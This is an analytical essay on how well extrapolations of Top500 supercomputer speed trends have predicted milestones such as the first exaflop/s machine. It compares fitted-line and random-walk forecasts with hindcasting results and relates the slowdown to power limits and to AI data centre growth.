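| When will a single machine be fast enough for a given task? | Speed of the largest machine | 22.5 months on Linpack, 7 months for AI data centres |
| When will a given amount of computation become affordable? | Performance per dollar, combined with spending | 20 months for performance per dollar |
| How much computation will the largest AI models use? | Training compute | 5.2 months |

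Even the size of the largest AI data centre may become a poor guide to training compute. If no single site can get enough electricity, developers can spread a training run over several, as Google DeepMind reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. Pilz and colleagues suggest that researchers may then have to track each company's total computing capacity instead of its largest machine.

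## How extrapolations from Top500 fits have turned out

Around 2000, forecasters who extended the Top500's trends predicted the next milestones to within about a year. Forecasters who used the same method in the early 2010s predicted the first exaflop/s machine two or three years too early. The error has grown since then, and extending the 1993–2013 trend to the present gives a top speed 55 times too high.

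### The early forecasts

The editors of the list published their first long-range forecast when they had six years of data. Strohmaier et al. (1999), in *The marketplace for high performance computers*, fitted straight lines to the logarithms of speed at several ranks. Speed at rank 500 had doubled every year, and the other series they plotted had grown about 1.8-fold a year. They extended the lines and predicted that a machine would reach 100 teraflop/s by 2005 and that no machine below 1 teraflop/s would make the list by then. They also speculated that yearly doubling would produce a petaflop/s machine around 2009.

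All three forecasts were good. BlueGene/L passed 100 teraflop/s in 2005, and the slowest machine on the June 2005 list ran at just over 1 teraflop/s. Roadrunner passed 1 petaflop/s in June 2008.

Two of the editors later repeated the forecast. Simon did so in *Five Trends in Supercomputing for the Next Five Years* (2002), and Strohmaier did so with the list's co-founder, Meuer, in *Supercomputing* (2003). These repetitions should not count as separate successes. But Feitelson, using separate fits to the lists of 1997–2003, predicted similar dates: 2005 for 1 teraflop/s at rank 500, and 2008 or 2009 for 1 petaflop/s at rank 1.

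Stating these forecasts as dates makes them look more precise than they were. When speed nearly doubles every year, a forecast that is off by a year gets the speed wrong by a factor of almost two. The forecast date also depended on which machines were included in the fit. A line fitted only to the No. 1 machines from November 1993 to November 1998 reaches 1 petaflop/s in early 2011, two and a half years after Roadrunner reached that speed.

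Feitelson's formula for speed by rank and date was much less accurate over a longer period. In November 2003, the 100th machine ran at 1.142 teraflop/s. With a doubling time of 1.15 years, the formula predicts 20 doublings by November 2026, which would put the 100th machine at 1.2 exaflop/s. The actual 100th machine runs at 22.74 petaflop/s, according to Tom's Hardware, so the prediction is 53 times too high.

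Feitelson also estimated that a machine at rank r would stay on the list for 7.2 − log₂.₃₆₅ r years, or 7.2 years for a No. 1 machine. Tianhe-1A, the No. 1 of November 2010, was fast enough to qualify for about 15 years.

### The first exaflop/s machine

By 2014, growth across the list as a whole had slowed, but TOP500's projections that June still showed a No. 1 machine reaching 1 exaflop/s around 2020, as Vice reported. The line fitted to the No. 1 machines of 1993–2013 reaches that speed in mid-2019. Frontier was the first machine on the list to reach it, with 1.102 exaflop/s in May 2022, according to TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022).

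Horst Simon, one of the list's editors, bet against the trend in 2010, staking $1,000 that nobody would have an exascale machine by 2019, then the widely expected date. A year later, Thomas Lippert of the Jülich research centre in Germany offered to double the stakes, according to Scientific Computing World. insideHPC's *Wagering Against Exascale* (2013) gives the deadline as 2020, but Simon was right on either date.

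Simon argued that the methods that had predicted the first teraflop/s and petaflop/s machines no longer applied, according to Bio-IT World's *The Elusive Exascale* (2013). His argument relied on a judgement about causes, which a fit to past speeds could not provide. But his judgement was not always better than a trend. He offered in a TOP500 interview, *No Exascale for You*, to bet that all of the top ten would use graphics processors or other accelerators by 2015. The K computer, which had none, was still in the top ten in November 2015, and two machines in today's top ten, LineShine and Fugaku, have none either.

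### Government roadmaps

Many of the dates people quoted for exascale came from government plans, not from fits. A plan can fail because of a design problem or a budget cut even if the general trend continues.

| Plan | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear weapons laboratories, as of 1999 | 100 teraflop/s by April 2003 | 2005 |
| Japan's Earth Simulator, as of 1999 | 30 teraflop/s by 2002 | 35.9 teraflop/s in 2002 |
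| US exascale programme | 2018, then 2020, then 2023–2025 | May 2022 |
| Japan's Post-K, later named Fugaku | 2020, then 2021 or 2022 | No. 1 in June 2020, at less than half an exaflop/s |
| China's exascale programme | 2020 | No exaflop/s machine on the list until 2026 |

The first two rows come from Strohmaier et al., the successive American dates from The Next Platform, and the Japanese and Chinese targets from The Next Platform's *Exascale Might Prove To Be More Than A Grand Challenge*. China's result is uncertain because its laboratories stopped submitting their best machines.

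In 1999 the editors noticed that their trend line reached 100 teraflop/s one to two years after the American government's target, and the trend proved more accurate than the target. But the trend was a poor guide to the Earth Simulator. NEC had a contract to build it by 2002 and delivered it on time, with about three times the speed that growth of 1.8-fold a year from the 1999 leader would have given. A signed contract for a particular machine can therefore be better evidence than a trend, at least a few years ahead.

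The later American and Japanese dates were too pessimistic. Frontier arrived before the revised American date. Fugaku topped the list in the year first planned, despite reports of a delay of one to two years, but it fell short of an exaflop/s on Linpack.

### The 2015 outlook

In 2015 the Top500 editors, Strohmaier and colleagues, wrote that performance would probably grow about 100-fold over the next decade instead of the historical 1,000-fold. From November 2015 to November 2025, the speed of the No. 1 machine rose 53-fold, from 33.9 petaflop/s to 1.809 exaflop/s. The forecast was too high by a factor of 1.9, compared with 19 for an extrapolation of the historical rate.

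The choice of decade makes the forecast look slightly more accurate. Tianhe-2 was in its third year at the top in November 2015, so a faster machine was overdue. From November 2016 to November 2026, the top speed rose only 24-fold.

The outlook was much less accurate for the bottom of the list, where the editors had first measured the slowdown. They had found that the speed of the No. 500 machine had grown 1.55-fold a year since 2008, a rate that would give 124-fold growth over 11 years. Between June 2015 and June 2026, it rose only 16-fold, from 165 teraflop/s to 2.662 petaflop/s. The editors had allowed for one slowdown, but growth then slowed again, as they had warned it could once progress in chips weakened.

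### Extending the 1993–2013 line to 2026

An analyst in November 2013 would have had little statistical reason to distrust the line for 1993–2013, which has an R-squared of 0.993 and residuals that look independent. Extended to November 2026, the line gives a base-2 logarithm of 15.397 + 23 × 0.9316 = 36.82, or 122 exaflop/s, which is 55 times LineShine's speed.

| November | Fitted line (exaflop/s) | Actual No. 1 (exaflop/s) | Line divided by actual |
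|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.8 |
| 2016 | 0.19 | 0.093 | 2.0 |
| 2019 | 1.3 | 0.149 | 8.9 |
| 2022 | 9.2 | 1.102 | 8.3 |
| 2026 | 122 | 2.198 | 55 |

The line passed LineShine's speed in about August 2020, so the record is now a little over six years behind the old trend. The first exaflop/s machine was about three years behind it.

The usual error bars would not have warned the analyst. A 95 percent prediction interval for a single new point combines the scatter around the line with the uncertainty in its slope and height:

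forecast ± 2.09 × s × √(1 + 1/n + d²/S)

Here s is the standard deviation of the residuals (0.503 doublings), n is the number of points (21), d is the distance from the middle of the data (23 years) and S is the sum of the fitted points' squared distances from that middle (770). The half-width is 1.39 doublings, a factor of 2.6, so the interval runs from 46 to 318 exaflop/s. The lower limit is 21 times LineShine's speed.

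The interval is so narrow because the formula assumes a constant growth rate. After 13 years, the error from that assumption was far larger than the errors the formula allowed for.

### Measuring forecast error by hindcasting

Researchers use hindcasting to measure how well a method forecasts, rather than how well it fits past data. They pick a past date, fit the model only to data from before that date, forecast a later value that they already know, and record the error. They repeat this for every possible starting date and horizon (the number of years between forecast and outcome).

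In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six formulas for forecasting the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy and computer hardware. They measured each error as the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual costs. They dropped one formula, which combined time and cumulative production, because it fitted past data well but forecast badly. For the other five, errors increased with the forecast horizon.

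Nagy and colleagues forecast from the fitted line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started instead from the latest value. They treated progress as a random walk with drift, in which every shock is permanent, so the old line is irrelevant to where the series goes next. The forecast for τ years ahead is

ln y(latest) + τ × average yearly gain

If the yearly shocks are independent, the typical error, apart from a correction for short samples, is

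K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly gains and m is the number of gains used to estimate the average. The first term, τ, reflects new shocks, which accumulate after the forecast. The second reflects the error in the estimated growth rate, which the forecaster repeats every year. It is small at first but overtakes the first term when the horizon is longer than the period of past data (τ greater than m).

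Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 improving technologies, with more than 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula implies, but the average squared error was about twice what independent shocks would produce. They could match the larger error by assuming that one year's shock partly carries over into the next. At the longest horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

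The calculation below applies the same test to the November No. 1 series, using the previous ten yearly gains for each forecast and comparing both starting points. A typical miss of 2 means that forecasts were typically too high or too low by a factor of two.

| Years ahead | Number of forecasts | Typical miss, starting from the latest value | Typical miss, starting from the fitted line | Typical miss expected for a random walk |
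|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 19 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 14 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 8.5 |

The starting point made almost no difference on average, but it mattered a lot in some years. In November 2011, the K computer had just quadrupled the top speed. A ten-year forecast starting from its speed was 35 times too high, compared with 11 times for the fitted line. In November 2015, Tianhe-2 had held the record for more than two years, and its speed already reflected the slowdown. A forecast starting from that speed was only 2.3 times too high, compared with 11 times for the fitted line.

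Of the 14 ten-year forecasts that started from the latest value, 12 were too high. The periods of these 12 overlap and most include the same slowdown, so they are not independent failures. The agreement with the random-walk formula at ten years is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

### What a random walk would have forecast in 2013

Starting from Tianhe-2 in November 2013 and adding the average gain of the previous 20 years gives 115 exaflop/s for November 2026, almost the same as the fitted line. The uncertainty is very different:

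| Method | Forecast for November 2026 (exaflop/s) | 95% range (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted line | 122 | 46 to 318 |
| Random walk with drift | 115 | 1 to 13,000 |
| Actual | 2.2 | |

The random walk's range includes the actual speed, and under the model the probability of a speed this low or lower is about 5 percent. But the range covers a factor of more than 10,000, which is too wide to be of much use to a laboratory for planning.

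The range is wide partly because supercomputer records come in large jumps. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.50 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The top speed on the November lists rose at nearly the same rate, 0.51, but with twice the standard deviation, 0.48. Across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also tended to be less predictable.

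Choosing how much past data to use is harder after the growth rate changes. Farmer and Lafond found that errors fell as they used more years of data, up to 16, the most they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. For the No. 1 series after 2013, fewer years of data gave smaller errors. In November 2020, a random-walk forecast based on the average gain since 1993 would have given 12.6 exaflop/s for 2026, nearly six times the actual figure. Using only the gains since 2013, it would have given 4.0 exaflop/s, less than twice the actual figure.

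A short window has its own risk. In November 2015, the average gain over the previous two years was zero because Tianhe-2 had led throughout, so an analyst who used only those years would have forecast no progress.

### When extrapolation is reasonable

The alternative to a trend is often an expert's opinion, but Farmer and Lafond point out that experts can share the same information, follow one another or have an interest in the result. Forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power, for example, were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Farmer and Lafond recommend using both experts and trends, though they did not test them on the same questions. The Top500 record supports that advice, since the trend was more accurate than the government's plan for 100 teraflop/s but less accurate than Simon's prediction for the exaflop/s.

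More complicated formulas have not improved forecasts much. In Nagy and colleagues' comparison, Wright's law, in which costs depend on how many units manufacturers have ever made, gave the best forecasts, but a simple exponential trend was almost as good. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one method forecast too much progress, the other usually did too, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

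A trend can also continue through changes in technology that nobody foresees. In 1999 the editors wrote that they could not reasonably predict the design of a petaflop/s machine, yet they predicted when one would appear to within about a year. In the meantime, manufacturers switched from faster clocks to more cores, and performance kept growing at about the same rate.

Extrapolation fails when whatever sustains the growth runs out. Before 2013, laboratories could keep buying larger machines that used more electricity, and power consumption doubled about every 23 months. Another 13 years of such growth would have raised it from Tianhe-2's 17.8 megawatts to about 2 gigawatts. LineShine achieves 52 gigaflop/s per watt, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026). A machine with that efficiency would need 2.3 gigawatts to reach the fitted line's 122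 exaflop/s.

An analyst in 2013 could have extended the power trend along with the speed trend and asked which laboratory would pay for a 2-gigawatt machine, even without knowing how efficient machines would be in 2026. There is still demand for computing, but the money now comes from other buyers. TOP500, quoted by ITPro, wrote in November 2026 that growth had moved to the AI industry's data centres.
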